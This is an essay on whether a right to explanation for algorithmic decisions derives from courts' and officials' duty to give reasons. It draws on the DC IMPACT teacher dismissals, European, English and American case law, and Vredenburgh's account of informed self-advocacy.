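# Does the duty to explain algorithmic decisions come from the older duty to give reasons?

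## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

In many countries, courts and public authorities have a legal duty to give reasons, which means they must state the grounds of fact and law for their decisions. In recent decades, authorities, employers and lenders have handed part of their decision-making to statistical models and machine learning, and scholars, campaigners and legislators have begun to ask that someone explain those decisions too. This demand is usually called the "right to explanation", a moral or legal claim to learn why someone made a decision. The claim belongs to the decision-subject, the person whom the decision is about and who bears its effects. It is still disputed whether this newer demand grows out of the older duty or needs some other basis.

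### The Washington teachers

One of the best-known cases comes from Washington, D.C., where the schools chancellor, Michelle Rhee, introduced a system called IMPACT in 2009 to rate teachers. For some teachers, half the rating came from a "value-added" score, an estimate of how much they had raised pupils' test results. Mathematica Policy Research built the model for the score. At the end of the 2010–11 school year, the district dismissed 206 teachers for low ratings, including Sarah Wysocki, who taught fifth grade. *Weapons of Math Destruction* (O'Neil, 2016) reports that she had excellent reviews from her principal and her pupils' parents. Education Week (2012), drawing on the Washington Post, also reported that she had good classroom observations but a low value-added score, and was dismissed.

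Wysocki could find nobody to tell her where the number came from. She had a suspicion, and the way the model works shows why it was reasonable. Isenberg and Hock (2012), who ran the calculation for Mathematica, describe it in *Measuring School and Teacher Value Added in DC, 2011-2012 School Year*. The model predicts the test score each pupil would have reached with an average Washington teacher, using the pupil's scores from the year before and facts such as poverty, special education status, command of English and attendance. A teacher's value added is roughly the actual average of the class minus its predicted average. Suppose the model predicts that a class will finish 5 points above the city average. If it finishes exactly 5 points above, the teacher counts as average. If it finishes 2 points above, she counts as worse than average, even though her pupils beat the city average.

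Anything that inflates last year's scores therefore counts against this year's teacher. Many of Wysocki's pupils came from an elementary school where 29 percent of children ranked as advanced readers, five times the district average, yet many struggled with simple sentences in her classroom. Newspapers later found high numbers of erasures on test papers from 41 schools, including that one. If someone had corrected the answers, the model's predictions for her class were too high from the start. Jason Kamras, the administrator who dealt with complaints about the scores, told the Washington Post that the erasures were "suggestive" but not conclusive, and that the district had treated her fairly.

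Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, pressed Kamras for months for details of the model, until he told her to wait for a technical report. She asked how he could justify judging people by "a measure for which you are unable to provide explanation".

The case is messier than most retellings of it. O'Neil writes as if the model had condemned all 206 teachers. But only teachers of mathematics and reading in grades 4 to 8 had an individual value-added score, according to the National Research Council's *Improving Teacher Quality* (2015), and the ratings of everyone else rested mostly on classroom observation. In the first round of dismissals, in 2010, such teachers made up 26 of the 165 who lost their jobs, by the count in The Hechinger Report's *Accountable to whom?*

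No technical report was available when the first dismissals came, as The Hechinger Report's *Were some D.C. teacher dismissals based on flawed calculations?* pointed out, but *Measuring School and Teacher Value Added for IMPACT and TEAM* (Isenberg and Hock, 2010) made the method's main features public that August, in nontechnical terms. The method relied mainly on multiple regression, a standard statistical technique. The National Research Council's committee still could not determine how the district turned a teacher's percentile rank into the final score on a scale from 1 to 4. Hess (2013), in *Quick Thoughts on the Screwed-Up DC IMPACT Ratings*, also quotes a Washington Post report that faulty calculations had given 44 teachers erroneous evaluations, and that the district had fired one of them. The district has since cut the weight of the value-added score from 50 percent of the rating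 to 35 percent in 2012–13 and then, according to DCPS's *Evolutions Overview* (2022), to 25 percent.

So a description of the formula existed by the time Wysocki lost her job, but she could not learn from it why her class had fallen short of its prediction, or why the shortfall showed that she taught badly.

### Where the demand might come from

Bax's question presupposes that an authority should not judge people by a measure it cannot explain. There are at least three accounts of where this requirement could come from.

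On one account, the duty to explain algorithmic decisions does come from the older duty to give reasons. Judges and officials already owe reasons, and they still owe them when a machine does part of the work. Deeks (2019), in *Judicial Demand for Explainable AI*, looks at criminal sentencing in the United States, where algorithms predict how likely a defendant is to commit further crimes. The judge who reads the prediction has to give reasons for the sentence, so she has her own motive for learning how the algorithm works. A broader version of this account bases the legal duty on a general moral right. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues for such a right, which would apply to opaque bureaucracies as much as to opaque software. Explainability may then not be a problem specific to algorithms. CITP's *What does it mean to ask for an “explainable” algorithm?*, a post from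 Princeton's technology policy centre, raises the possibility that there are only some commonsense principles that any decision system should meet.

A second account starts from general principles of justice and applies them to AI. John Basl and Ronald Sandler take this approach in the Atlantic Council's *Getting from commitment to content in AI and data ethics* (2021). They begin with people's equal worth and political standing. Systems that make decisions about people must respect that standing, and to check whether a system does, someone often has to understand what it is doing and how. This leads to a principle of transparency that does not depend on judges' traditional duties to the parties before them.

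The remaining account holds that AI needs its own principles. The political philosopher John Rawls called the main institutions of a society the subject of justice, meaning that principles of justice apply to them. If AI has become another such subject, because it shapes lives as institutions do but works differently, then principles designed for courts and markets may not fit it, and the demand for explanation would have to come from new principles.

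The answer affects who has to explain their decisions. A duty inherited from judges and officials plainly covers a benefits office, but much less clearly covers a bank or a dating site. A duty based on justice in general could cover private firms too, but we would then need a way to tell which decisions are important enough to need explaining.

Readers disagree about whether the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's data protection law, already contains a right to explanation. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes that some writers also defend the right on ethical and political grounds that do not depend on any statute.

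### Explanation, justification and motive

Justifying a decision is different from explaining it, and much of the later argument depends on the difference. Bax used the words "justify" and "explanation" together, and people tend not to distinguish them in ordinary speech.

In Vredenburgh's example, Aruna fails to collect her friend Myisha from the airport because she has fallen ill. This is a causal explanation because it identifies what brought the event about. It doesn't describe Aruna's motives, since illness is not a reason she acted on. If she had stayed at home out of spite, citing that motive would be what Vredenburgh calls an intentional explanation. A justification, which Vredenburgh calls a "normative explanation", gives the considerations that count in favour of what someone did. If staying at home spared Myisha an infection, that would count in favour of it even if the thought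 never crossed Aruna's mind.

The same distinctions apply to Wysocki's dismissal. The causal explanation is that her pupils scored lower than predicted, the resulting value-added score made up half of her rating and outweighed her good observations, and her total fell below the district's threshold. A justification would need to show that a low value-added score is good evidence of poor teaching, and that poor teaching on this evidence is a fair ground for dismissal. Under professional testing standards, anyone who uses pupils' test scores to evaluate teachers should supply evidence that the inference is valid, and the National Research Council found that Washington, like most states with such models, had not yet collected it. As for motive, O'Neil believes the district wanted better teaching and distrusted the judgment of administrators who might be friends with bad teachers; she sees no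 witch hunt. A regression has no motives, but the people who commissioned it do, and they can mean well and still lack a justification.

Even a single event can have several true causal explanations. Selbst (2017), in *Regulating Inscrutable Systems*, gives the example of a shattered glass. It shattered because somebody dropped it, because glass is brittle, and because the ground is harder than the glass. A person annoyed at having to sweep up the shards wants a different explanation than a chemistry class does. Similarly, a request to explain a model's output is incomplete until we know what the asker means to do with the answer.

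Basl and Sandler observe that knowing the inferences behind a system's decisions will not always justify those decisions. People overlook this because they usually move so quickly from a causal explanation to a justification. When they hear that a lender turned someone down for missing six payments, they see at once why that might be a sensible ground. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that people make this step by intuition without acknowledging it, and that machine learning often leaves them unable to rely on intuition, because people value the technique precisely for finding patterns that intuition would miss.

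### Why a model can be hard to explain

Secrecy is the simplest obstacle. A firm may guard its model as a trade secret, and an authority may fear that people who know the rules will game them. O'Neil reports that both motives lay behind the black box in Washington. A court or a legislature could remove this obstacle by ordering disclosure.

Disclosure helps less when the reader lacks the training to use it. Selbst lists the need for specialised knowledge as a separate barrier, and most Washington teachers would have learned very little from a page of regression coefficients.

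Complexity is a deeper problem than secrecy because it can prevent even experts from understanding a system. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automatic Decision Tools*, quotes Selbst and Barocas, who define an inscrutable system as one whose rules are so numerous, complicated and interdependent that people cannot in practice inspect or understand them. A large neural network is the usual example. Its engineers can print every number inside it and still be unable to explain how it turned an application form into a score. A model is therefore opaque when people cannot trace its outputs to understandable grounds, because it is secret, too complex or both.

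Another difficulty can remain even when a model is disclosed and simple. Suppose a lender's model gives a lower score to everyone who applies after midnight. The rule is easy to understand, but nobody can say what the hour has to do with repaying a loan. Selbst and Barocas call such models nonintuitive. They criticize laws and technical methods for focusing almost entirely on inscrutability and so neglecting this problem. They propose looking beyond the model to the process that produced it, and asking its developers to explain their choices.

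Engineers usually offer one of two kinds of technical explanation for complex models. The first assigns feature contributions by dividing the difference between a particular output and the model's average output among the inputs. In a simple regression, each input's exact contribution is its weight multiplied by its distance from its average. For example, if each extra point on last year's test raises a class's predicted score by 0.6, a class that scored 10 points above average on that test has 6 points added to its prediction. In a neural network the inputs interact, so there is no single correct way to divide the difference, and different methods can give different contributions.

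A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. For example, if these pupils had scored 8 points lower last year, the same results this year would have put their teacher in a higher category. Such explanations are easy to read and need not reveal the inside of the model. But there are usually many true ones for any output, so somebody has to choose which to give.

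With an opaque model, explanations are often post hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the output by approximating the model. One technique that Vredenburgh describes builds a simpler model with explicit rules and tests whether its outputs match those of the original on new inputs. A close match is reassuring, but two models can produce the same outputs in different ways, and an explanation is faithful only if it reports what produced the output. Even a faithful list of the inputs' contributions, or an accurate counterfactual, is a causal explanation, which doesn't establish whether those inputs *ought* to have counted.

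### A refused care allowance

Welfare offices have already had trouble with much cruder tools. Vredenburgh describes an algorithm that the Australian government used to detect overpaid benefits. It spread each claimant's yearly income evenly across the fortnights of the year. Many people with seasonal or precarious work, who had earned little or nothing in some fortnights, received debt notices in error. This method is at least simple enough to explain in a sentence once someone publishes it.

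From here on, this report uses an invented case with a less tractable model. A parent looks after a disabled child at home and applies to a public authority for a care allowance. Under the statute, the only test is whether care at home is a necessary consequence of the child's impairment. The authority runs the claim through a fraud-risk model, which gives it a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means the claim more closely resembles past claims that investigators marked as fraudulent. This claim scores 0.71, above the authority's threshold of 0.60, and the authority refuses the allowance. The model is opaque, so the official who signs the letter can see the score and the threshold but cannot explain why the claim scored above the threshold. The parent writes back to ask why the authority refused.

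## Why courts and public authorities must give reasons, and when they need not

Whether the authority must give the parent reasons depends partly on where the parent lives. Most legal systems require officials to give reasons for at least some decisions, but they differ on which decisions and how much the official must say. The rules for judges are a little simpler.

### Reasoned judgments

The European Court of Human Rights reads Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair trial, as requiring national courts to give reasons. The standard illustration is *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994). A lessor had sued Mr. Ruiz Torija over some machines on the premises. Ruiz Torija replied that the lessor was too late, because the law allowed 15 years to sue and the machines had been there for almost 28. The Spanish court decided for the lessor without mentioning the time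 limit, and the European Court found that this violated Article 6. According to the summary in Inimõigustegiid's *Euroopa Inimõiguste Kohus*, courts need not answer every argument in detail, and how much they have to say varies with the nature of the decision. But the Spanish court had to address the time limit, because that argument would have won the case if it was right.

Judge Bernhardt disagreed. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Bernhardt*, he argued that national courts needed considerable flexibility in choosing which arguments to answer, and that the Strasbourg court should intervene only when a national court had more or less obviously overlooked an essential argument.

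The majority's approach is still the law. *The obligation to give reasons for a refusal* (2026), a guide by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights, explains that the duty is meant to protect against arbitrariness, so the parties should be able to understand the decision and see that the court heard them. They can expect an express reply to any submission that is decisive for the outcome.

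Two German cases from December 2025 show when a court must explain its refusal to refer a question to another court. A country's highest courts must refer questions of European Union law to the EU's court unless the question is irrelevant, the EU court has already answered it, or the answer is obvious. In *Gondert*, the applicant had made a precise and detailed request for a referral, and the German court rejected it without addressing the point. That breached Article 6, since the court should at least have indicated which exception it was relying on. In *De Simone*, the applicant had only complained in broad terms that German law conflicted with EU law, so the court did not have to give reasons for not referring the matter. How much a court must explain therefore depends partly on how precisely someone has asked. The European Court of Human Rights also does not correct a national court's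 errors of law in these cases, so a court can satisfy the duty even if its reason is wrong.

### Officials in the EU, Denmark, Germany and France

The right to good administration in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the EU's institutions to give reasons for their decisions. National authorities can have a similar duty when they apply EU law. *Reasoned Administration* (Mashaw, 2007) discusses *Heylens*, a 1987 case about a football trainer's right to work in another member state. The EU court held that if an authority turns a worker down, he must be able to learn why, because otherwise he cannot tell whether there is any point in going to court. The authority could put its reasons in the refusal or supply them later on request.

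Germany's administrative procedure code of 1976 generally requires every written or electronic decision to state the essential facts and law behind it. Danish law requires reasons that cover the whole decision and truthfully set out its grounds. Officials may use standard wording but must tie it to the circumstances of the case. The French constitution imposes no general duty to give reasons, but a statute of 1979 and a code of 2016 require a written account of the legal and factual considerations. The parent would have a right to reasons in all three countries.

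### England and *Doody*

Under English common law, by contrast, officials have no general duty to give reasons. The Court of Appeal repeated this for local authorities in *Regina v Kensington and Chelsea London Borough Council Ex Parte Grillo* (1995). In *R v Bristol City Council, ex parte Bailey*, reported in Estates Gazette, the High Court held that the council's housing committee could refuse the owners of a house a renovation grant without saying why. Many statutes do require reasons for particular kinds of decision. A duty covering officials in general was still only a government proposal when the Solicitor-General answered a question about it in the House of Lords (Hansard, 1998).

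Judges have filled some of the remaining gap, most famously in *Doody*, which the House of Lords decided in 1993. Four men were serving mandatory life sentences for murder. After taking private advice from the judges, the Home Secretary had fixed a "penal element" for each man, the years in custody he thought retribution and deterrence required. The prisoners could work out these figures, which ranged from 11 to 20 years, from the dates of their first parole reviews. The Home Secretary refused to tell them how he had arrived at the figures.

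His counsel argued that each man already knew the facts of his crime and could work out the reasons from them. Lord Mustill, who gave the only full speech, disagreed because a prisoner knew what material the trial court had seen, but not what the judges and the minister had made of it, or whether the minister had seen anything else. The minister also often departed from the judges' advice, so the right number of years was hardly obvious.

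Lord Mustill accepted that the law recognised no general duty to give reasons, but he found one in this case on two grounds. The first was fairness. A robber hears his lawyer argue about the sentence in open court and hears the judge explain it, whereas a murderer was simply given a date: "The distant oracle has spoken, and that is that." The second was judicial review, in which a court checks whether an official has acted lawfully. The prisoners could challenge the Home Secretary's decision this way, but a prisoner who knew only his crime and the number of years set had virtually no means of finding out whether anything had gone wrong. The Home Secretary therefore had to disclose his reasoning and the gist of the judges' advice, though not the documents themselves.

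*Doody* did not create a general duty to give reasons. Later in 1993 a court held that a prisoner was entitled to reasons for his security category, according to LCCSA's *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex parte Duggan* (1993). But a dental institute failed to obtain reasons for the low rating a funding council had given its research. The judge, Stephen Sedley, distinguished decisions whose nature and impact routinely call for reasons from decisions where something in the particular case has to trigger the duty. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 6 Notes on key cases* reports that he put the rating in the second group and did not find it aberrant enough to need explaining. The duty was triggered in *Cunningham*, where, according to Oxford University Press' *Reasons*, a board awarded a prison officer less than half the compensation he could have expected from an employment tribunal,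 gave no reasons, and was subject to no appeal.

The trigger test often excludes the people who most need reasons, because the decisions about them look normal from the outside and they have nothing odd to point to. Lord Mustill's argument from judicial review applies to them as much as to the four prisoners, but English courts haven't extended it to them.

### The American test

In the United States, a person's right to reasons usually comes with a right to a hearing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), a case about stopping welfare payments, the Supreme Court said that the official who decides after the hearing should state his reasons and indicate the evidence he relied on, though he need not write a full opinion. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much procedure the Constitution requires by weighing three things: the importance of the person's interest, the risk of error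 and how far an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the burden on the government. If written reasons would let claimants overturn two wrongful refusals in every hundred, giving them could easily be worth the officials' time for claimants who live on the money, but not for people applying for parking permits.

Courts also demand reasons for their own purposes. A federal statute, the Administrative Procedure Act, tells them to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", and they cannot judge this without knowing why the agency acted. In *Overton Park* (1971), the Secretary of Transportation had chosen a route for a highway without recording his reasons. When opponents sued, he offered sworn statements. The Supreme Court called them "post hoc" rationalizations and sent the case back for a proper inquiry, in which officials might have to testify. (Lawyers use "post hoc" here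 for reasons that an agency supplies after the event, which is different from a post hoc explanation of a model.)

The best-known statement of what an agency must show is the Supreme Court's decision in *State Farm* (1983). The federal traffic safety agency had required carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seatbelts. Carmakers planned to use automatic belts that people could easily detach. In 1981 the agency concluded that too many would detach them, and it scrapped the whole requirement.

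The Court found this arbitrary. If the belts were ineffective, the logical response was to require airbags, which the agency still considered effective, but it had not written one sentence about that option. In court, lawyers defending the decision suggested that airbags might be hard to install in small cars, but the Court disregarded this argument because the agency had not given it as a reason.

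The agency's case against the belts was better but still inadequate. It said it could not reliably predict even a 5-point rise in seatbelt use. In surveys of drivers who already had automatic belts, use had more than doubled, but the agency thought these drivers were not typical, and the Court deferred to that judgment. However, the agency had not considered inertia. Someone has to fasten a manual belt on every trip, whereas an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until somebody detaches it. Between 20 and 50 percent of motorists wore belts on some occasions, and inertia gave reason to think they would wear automatic belts more often. The agency may have had grounds for rejecting this argument, but the Court required it to state them.

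The Court requires an agency to show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". An agency fails this test if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, or offers an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to be the product of expertise. The Court will accept an unclear decision if it can reasonably follow the agency's path, but it won't supply missing reasons itself. *Chenery Unmasked*, named after the 1943 case that established this rule, argues that a blanket ban on reasons given after the decision is too rigid because relying on them is sometimes sensible.

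### What a statement of reasons has to contain

Despite their differences, these systems require reasons to have roughly the same content. The official must state the legal rule and the facts found, explain how the rule applies to those facts, and address any point that could have changed the result. The EU's code of good administrative behaviour adds that officials should avoid "brief or vague grounds". If they send a standard letter because a decision affects many people in the same way, they should afterwards give an individual explanation to anyone who asks.

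A sufficient letter to the parent might say that the statute covers only children whose impairment makes care at home necessary, that a specialist's report describes the child as able to attend a day centre, and that the authority therefore refuses the allowance. The parent could then object that the report is two years old. A letter saying that the claim scored 0.71 against a threshold of 0.60 would be a causal explanation, and a true one, but it gives no ground that the statute recognises and nothing the parent could dispute. (Whether an authority that relied on an opaque model can honestly write the better letter is a separate problem.)

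Real letters are often closer to the bad one. Slosser (2022), in *Thoughts on the Black Box*, says that someone refused a benefit usually receives boilerplate stating the rules, a statement that the information provided did not meet the criteria, and instructions for appealing. Slosser thinks machines should be held to the same standard as human officials, but concedes that keeping that standard at its current level could entrench officials' reluctance to go into detail.

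The law also does little to check that the stated reasons are the ones that led to the decision. Under *United States v. Morgan* (1941), once an American official has given reasons at the time of the decision, courts do not investigate what he was thinking unless there are signs of corruption or bad faith. Judges' stated reasons may also differ from their real ones. Schauer (2009), in *Thinking Like a Lawyer*, describes the view of the Legal Realists, a group of American jurists, that judges tend to see the result they want immediately and only then look for law to support it. How often this happens is disputed, but Schauer takes it to be conventional wisdom that opinions present choices as if earlier cases had compelled them. The duty therefore reliably produces a justification that the decider must publicly commit to, but that justification may not reflect the decider's actual motives,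 even in Denmark, where the law requires the reasons to be truthful.

### What the reasons are for

The courts in *Heylens* and *Doody* mostly had appeal and review in mind, because people need reasons to find errors and judges need them to correct errors. Having to give reasons may also make the decider more careful before anyone complains. On Mashaw's reading of *Goldberg*, a hearing is less likely to be a charade if the official has to link the outcome to the rules and evidence from the hearing. Judges sometimes say that a judgment "will not write" when the result seemed right until they tried to put the argument on paper.

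Stiglitz notes in *Bureaucratic Reasoning* that hardly anyone has studied reason-giving empirically and that sceptics have long doubted whether it works. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) cite research in which having to explain a decision had both good and bad effects on people's choices.

Reasons also guide later cases, because a reason is nearly always broader than the decision it supports. In Schauer's example, a man who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he'll carry one whenever rain is forecast. Similarly, after the US Supreme Court struck down Connecticut's contraception law because it invaded privacy, lawyers could invoke privacy in cases that had nothing to do with contraception. Schauer compares giving a reason to making a promise, because others rely on it and the court is therefore committed to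 it unless it can show a relevant difference. If the authority tells our parent that a place at a day centre rules out the allowance, the next parent, who has no such place, can hold the authority to that reason. Courts sometimes break these commitments. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the Supreme Court held that private racial discrimination becomes the state's act once the state's courts enforce it, but it then declined to apply that reasoning to wills and trespass.

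Mashaw thinks all of this leaves out the most important purpose, respect for the person. He borrows from the philosopher John Gardner the idea that rational beings need reasons for what they do, because otherwise their own lives make no sense to them. An authority that coerces people without giving reasons ignores their rationality and treats them as objects of the law. Mashaw argues that in a democracy this is also a political wrong. Because the official is unelected, the decision is legitimate only if there are reasons why the people subject to it could accept it as serving a recognisable common purpose, even when they disagree with it. If he is right, the right to reasons is fundamental and does not depend on a right to a hearing or an appeal.

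This is hard to sustain as a reading of existing law, and Mashaw admits that courts in both Europe and America talk almost exclusively about review and accountability. As evidence that the law already goes further, he notes that the EU treaty required reasons for general regulations, although EU law gave no right to judicial review of every general decision. He also notes that the Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to give grounds when they deny certain written requests. But legislators might want reasons on record simply to monitor agencies, as Mashaw himself mentions. And in *Doody*, where an appeal to dignity would have been natural, Lord Mustill doubted that it helped to speak of prisoners' rights or of "simple humanity".

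Mashaw's case is much stronger as an argument about what the law *should* be. It explains why it would still seem wrong for the Home Secretary to refuse to discuss any of the numbers, even if all of them were correct. It also implies a far wider duty than any of these legal systems has adopted. Mashaw accepts that courts could not enforce all of that duty and would leave part of it to ombudsmen and codes of conduct.

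### Who need not give reasons

Judges make most of their rulings without giving reasons. Schauer points out that a trial judge who had to explain every "sustained" or "overruled" objection could not keep the trial moving, and that the US Supreme Court declines to hear thousands of cases a year without saying why. Under European law, a court that rejects an application as inadmissible need not explain why it did not refer the applicant's question of EU law to the Court of Justice, because no answer could have changed the result.

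Many of these exceptions exist because giving reasons takes time and effort. Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that a doctor who explained every diagnosis to a colleague might make fewer mistakes but would see fewer patients, which is why we ask it of new doctors and not of experienced ones. They think people generally demand explanations when a decision affects someone other than the decider, there is something to gain from discovering a mistake, and there is some reason to suspect one. Justice Thurgood Marshall, however, wrote that "it is not burdensome to give reasons when reasons exist". He was dissenting in a 1972 case about a teacher whose contract a state college had declined to renew. The majority held that a teacher without tenure had no legal entitlement to the job, so the Constitution did not require the college to explain.

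Schauer adds that a court that gives a broad reason commits itself in future cases whose facts it cannot foresee, so a judge who says little may be prudent and not just lazy.

Secrecy can also be a ground for not giving reasons. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that decisions about national security may be exempt from any duty to explain. *Doody* suggests that partial disclosure is sometimes possible, since the judges had advised the Home Secretary in confidence and the prisoners still got the gist of that advice.

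The jury is the most striking exception, because it can send someone to prison for life and nobody can make it explain why it believed one witness over another. Schauer argues that it's hard enough to get twelve people to agree on a verdict without asking them to agree on the reasons too. He also compares jurors to voters in a secret ballot, whose choices outsiders are not supposed to evaluate. Doshi-Velez and colleagues report two further arguments. Jurors who had to explain themselves in public might choose the popular verdict over the legally correct one. And if losing parties could challenge the jury's reasoning, trials would slow down and the public would lose confidence in the results.

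These arguments aren't equally good. Appellate judges also sit in groups and disagree about reasons, and they deal with this by writing separate opinions. The argument about confidence is uncomfortable because it assumes that people trust verdicts more when they can't see how the jury reached them. The worry about public pressure is the hardest to answer, because jurors afterwards have to live among the people who would read their reasons.

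In an American criminal trial, the jury convicts without explanation, but the judge must explain the sentence. This difference depends on who is deciding and whether the decision is meant to be reviewed, not on how much it affects the person. Doshi-Velez and colleagues also attribute some of the variation to "a degree of historical accident". That is probably the best explanation of why a refused applicant has a general right to reasons in Denmark but may have to find a specific statute in England.

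A right to explanation derived from this duty will vary in the same ways. It will be strong where an official decides about someone's liberty or livelihood and a court can review the decision, and weak or absent for a research rating or a discretionary grant. It will also reflect the same historical accidents. A right that holds wherever an algorithm makes an important decision needs a basis that doesn't depend on what a particular legal system requires of its officials.

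## A general moral right to reasons, and what would follow for algorithms

A moral right could provide that basis, because people would have it whatever their country's law required. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh introduces the idea with Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*. Officers arrest Josef K. but cannot tell him the charge, and he is executed about a year later without learning it or the rules of the court. Vredenburgh's argument applies to every institution that is fair and legitimate only if people can stand up for themselves within it, so it does not depend on any complaint unique to algorithms.

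### Informed self-advocacy

Vredenburgh adopts the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that a right limits what decision-makers may do at their own discretion. Such limits are a burden, so they need to be justified. A limit must protect a weighty and widespread interest that is under threat, and do so better than the alternatives would. Its burdens must also be tolerable, meaning that nobody, including the people who bear them, could reasonably reject the arrangement.

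She calls this interest "informed self-advocacy", and it consists of three abilities. Representation is the ability to explain one's interests and values to the people who make the rules, who may otherwise misjudge them. Agency is the ability to plan around the rules, as students do when they spend years getting the qualifications for a profession. Accountability is the ability to make decision-makers correct mistakes and unfair treatment. Agency depends partly on accountability, since it is hardly rational to spend years qualifying for a post if nobody will correct the mistake when an employer misreads your certificate. Josef K. has none of these abilities. He does not know the rules, so he cannot set out to obey them or show that he has.

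Vredenburgh thinks people need informed self-advocacy because they live under institutions that are both hierarchical and non-voluntary, so this need, unlike the need for food, does not arise in every kind of society. In a hierarchy, some people can set rules for others and penalties for breaking them. Knowledge is also scattered, so the people at the top may not know what those below them want, and those below may not know the rules. But hierarchies are often very useful, and she does not think every difference in rank justifies expensive safeguards. Safeguards become necessary when people cannot realistically stay out of the institution, either because it exercises power over them that they can't avoid or because it distributes goods that matter to justice and are too valuable to go without.

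This test covers private firms as well as the state. One of her examples is an online platform that automatically removes workers whose ratings fall below a certain level. The test would presumably not require a golf club with secret admission rules to explain itself.

To show that the interest is weighty enough, Vredenburgh appeals to the common view that the state may punish people only if they had the opportunity to obey. People don't have that opportunity if they can't find out what the rules are. Similarly, competition for jobs is unfair if only some applicants can learn what the employer is looking for. These examples work best for decisions about things people can change. The parent who applies for the care allowance can't change the child's impairment, so learning the rules in advance would be of limited use. The parent needs accountability, a way to find out whether the authority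 has made a mistake.

### What the decision-maker would have to say

Vredenburgh works out what an explanation should contain by asking what information people need to use each of the three abilities. She concludes that they always need to know the relevant rules. For representation and accountability, they also need a justification, meaning the main reasons for the rule or for applying it as the decision-maker did. For agency, they need a causal explanation of what generally leads people to the result that the rule rewards, such as what makes borrowers likely to repay. This differs from the counterfactual explanations that engineers produce because it doesn't describe how the lender's model processed one application.

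She illustrates the need for justification with the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, which in 2017 asked for public comments on repealing its net neutrality rules. If it had asked only whether internet providers should have to treat all data equally, many people would not have understood the question, and most of the others would not have known what to consider. This is why American agencies that propose a rule also publish their reasons for it.

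One might reply that people only need evidence that something has gone wrong. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013. He was qualified, but every employer turned him down. All of them used personality tests, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. Doctors had diagnosed him with bipolar disorder about eighteen months earlier. None of the employers explained its decision, but the score was enough for his father to file a discrimination complaint with the federal agency responsible.

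Behm's father was a retired lawyer, however, and Vredenburgh points out that most applicants in Behm's position would never have complained. Suppose a woman learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score. She probably won't know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that the link is doubtful. She needs to know the employer's supposed reason before she can see what is wrong with it.

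This is a good reply for applicants who have to look after themselves, but a regulator with access to the employer's records could find the problem even if nobody explained anything to the applicants. Vredenburgh accepts that evidence should sometimes come before a demand for an explanation. American regulators treat it as a warning sign if an employer hires members of a protected group at no more than 80 percent of the rate for the most successful group. If a firm hires half of its white applicants and 35 percent of its black applicants, the ratio is 70 percent, and the firm must justify its method. She thinks this often works better than asking every employer for its motives in advance, since motives are hard to detect in a single case.

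The most serious objection she considers is the cost of giving explanations. An explanation has to be true, because a false one leads people to waste their efforts, and intelligible, because people can't use one they don't understand. But a simple explanation of a complicated decision may leave out too much, and a detailed one may be useless to anyone without training. Tailoring explanations to each person would avoid both problems, but it would be very expensive for decision-makers.

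Vredenburgh's answer is that decision-makers should describe their rules at a high level, without reconstructing each decision, and that people should have free access to experts who could interpret the rules and argue on their behalf. An expert who sees many cases can also notice patterns that no single claimant could. Indiana's pilot of an automated system for welfare claims shows what happens without such help. Claimants received notices that read "failure to cooperate", whereas before they could telephone a caseworker and find out which form was missing or unsigned.

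On high-level descriptions, she cites the Australian benefits algorithm. Once campaigners publicised how it averaged people's income, claimants could correct their debts without learning how the office had processed their own files. This is encouraging, but the error was in the general method and was easy to see once someone pointed it out. A description of the general method would not reveal that an official had typed the wrong income into one person's file.

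### The symmetry thesis

Many people feel that they are owed an explanation *because* a machine made the decision. Philosophers call this the asymmetry thesis. On this view, when an algorithm diagnoses a patient's cancer, she has a special claim to an explanation, which she would not have if a doctor had made the same diagnosis. On the symmetry thesis, whether a human or a machine decides makes no moral difference in itself to what explanation someone is owed.

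Its defenders first reject the idea of a purely automated decision. People chose the training data, set the threshold and decided to install the system, and even a model that learns by itself does so because people put it to work. The defenders suggest calling decisions "dominantly" automated or "dominantly" human, depending on whether people did most of the work or bear most of the responsibility. If no sharp line separates the two, it is hard to see why automated decisions alone should give rise to a special moral claim.

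They then argue that delegating a decision to a machine is not a problem in itself. People let software choose their music and their route to work without feeling wronged, and many would be annoyed if a person did the choosing. Conversely, if an overworked doctor phones a patient, tells her that she has a heart condition and needs surgery, and hangs up without explaining, she has as much reason to complain as if a machine had sent the message.

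The first of these arguments is weaker than it appears. Even if there is no sharp line between human and automated decisions, someone who believes in the asymmetry could say that the claim to an explanation grows as people do less of the deciding. The music example doesn't help much either, because little depends on which song plays next. The telephone call is much more persuasive, because it shows that people can owe explanations for their own decisions for the same reasons that apply to a machine's. There could still be additional reasons that apply only to machines, and whether opacity is worse in a model than in a person is a separate dispute.

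The people behind the machine also matter because a right is a claim on somebody, and an algorithm can't owe anyone anything. When American and European politicians wanted answers from Facebook, they questioned Mark Zuckerberg. A patient can likewise question the hospital that bought the diagnostic system, the firm that built it or the doctor who relied on it.

### Explanation as a condition of making up one's mind

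Defenders of the symmetry thesis propose that the right to explanation comes from people's "deliberative agency" rather than from the use of a machine. Deliberative agency is the ability to reach judgments and make plans for reasons of one's own, whether or not those reasons are good. People need information to deliberate. For example, someone choosing between the train and the plane to Amsterdam has to know roughly how long each takes and what it costs.

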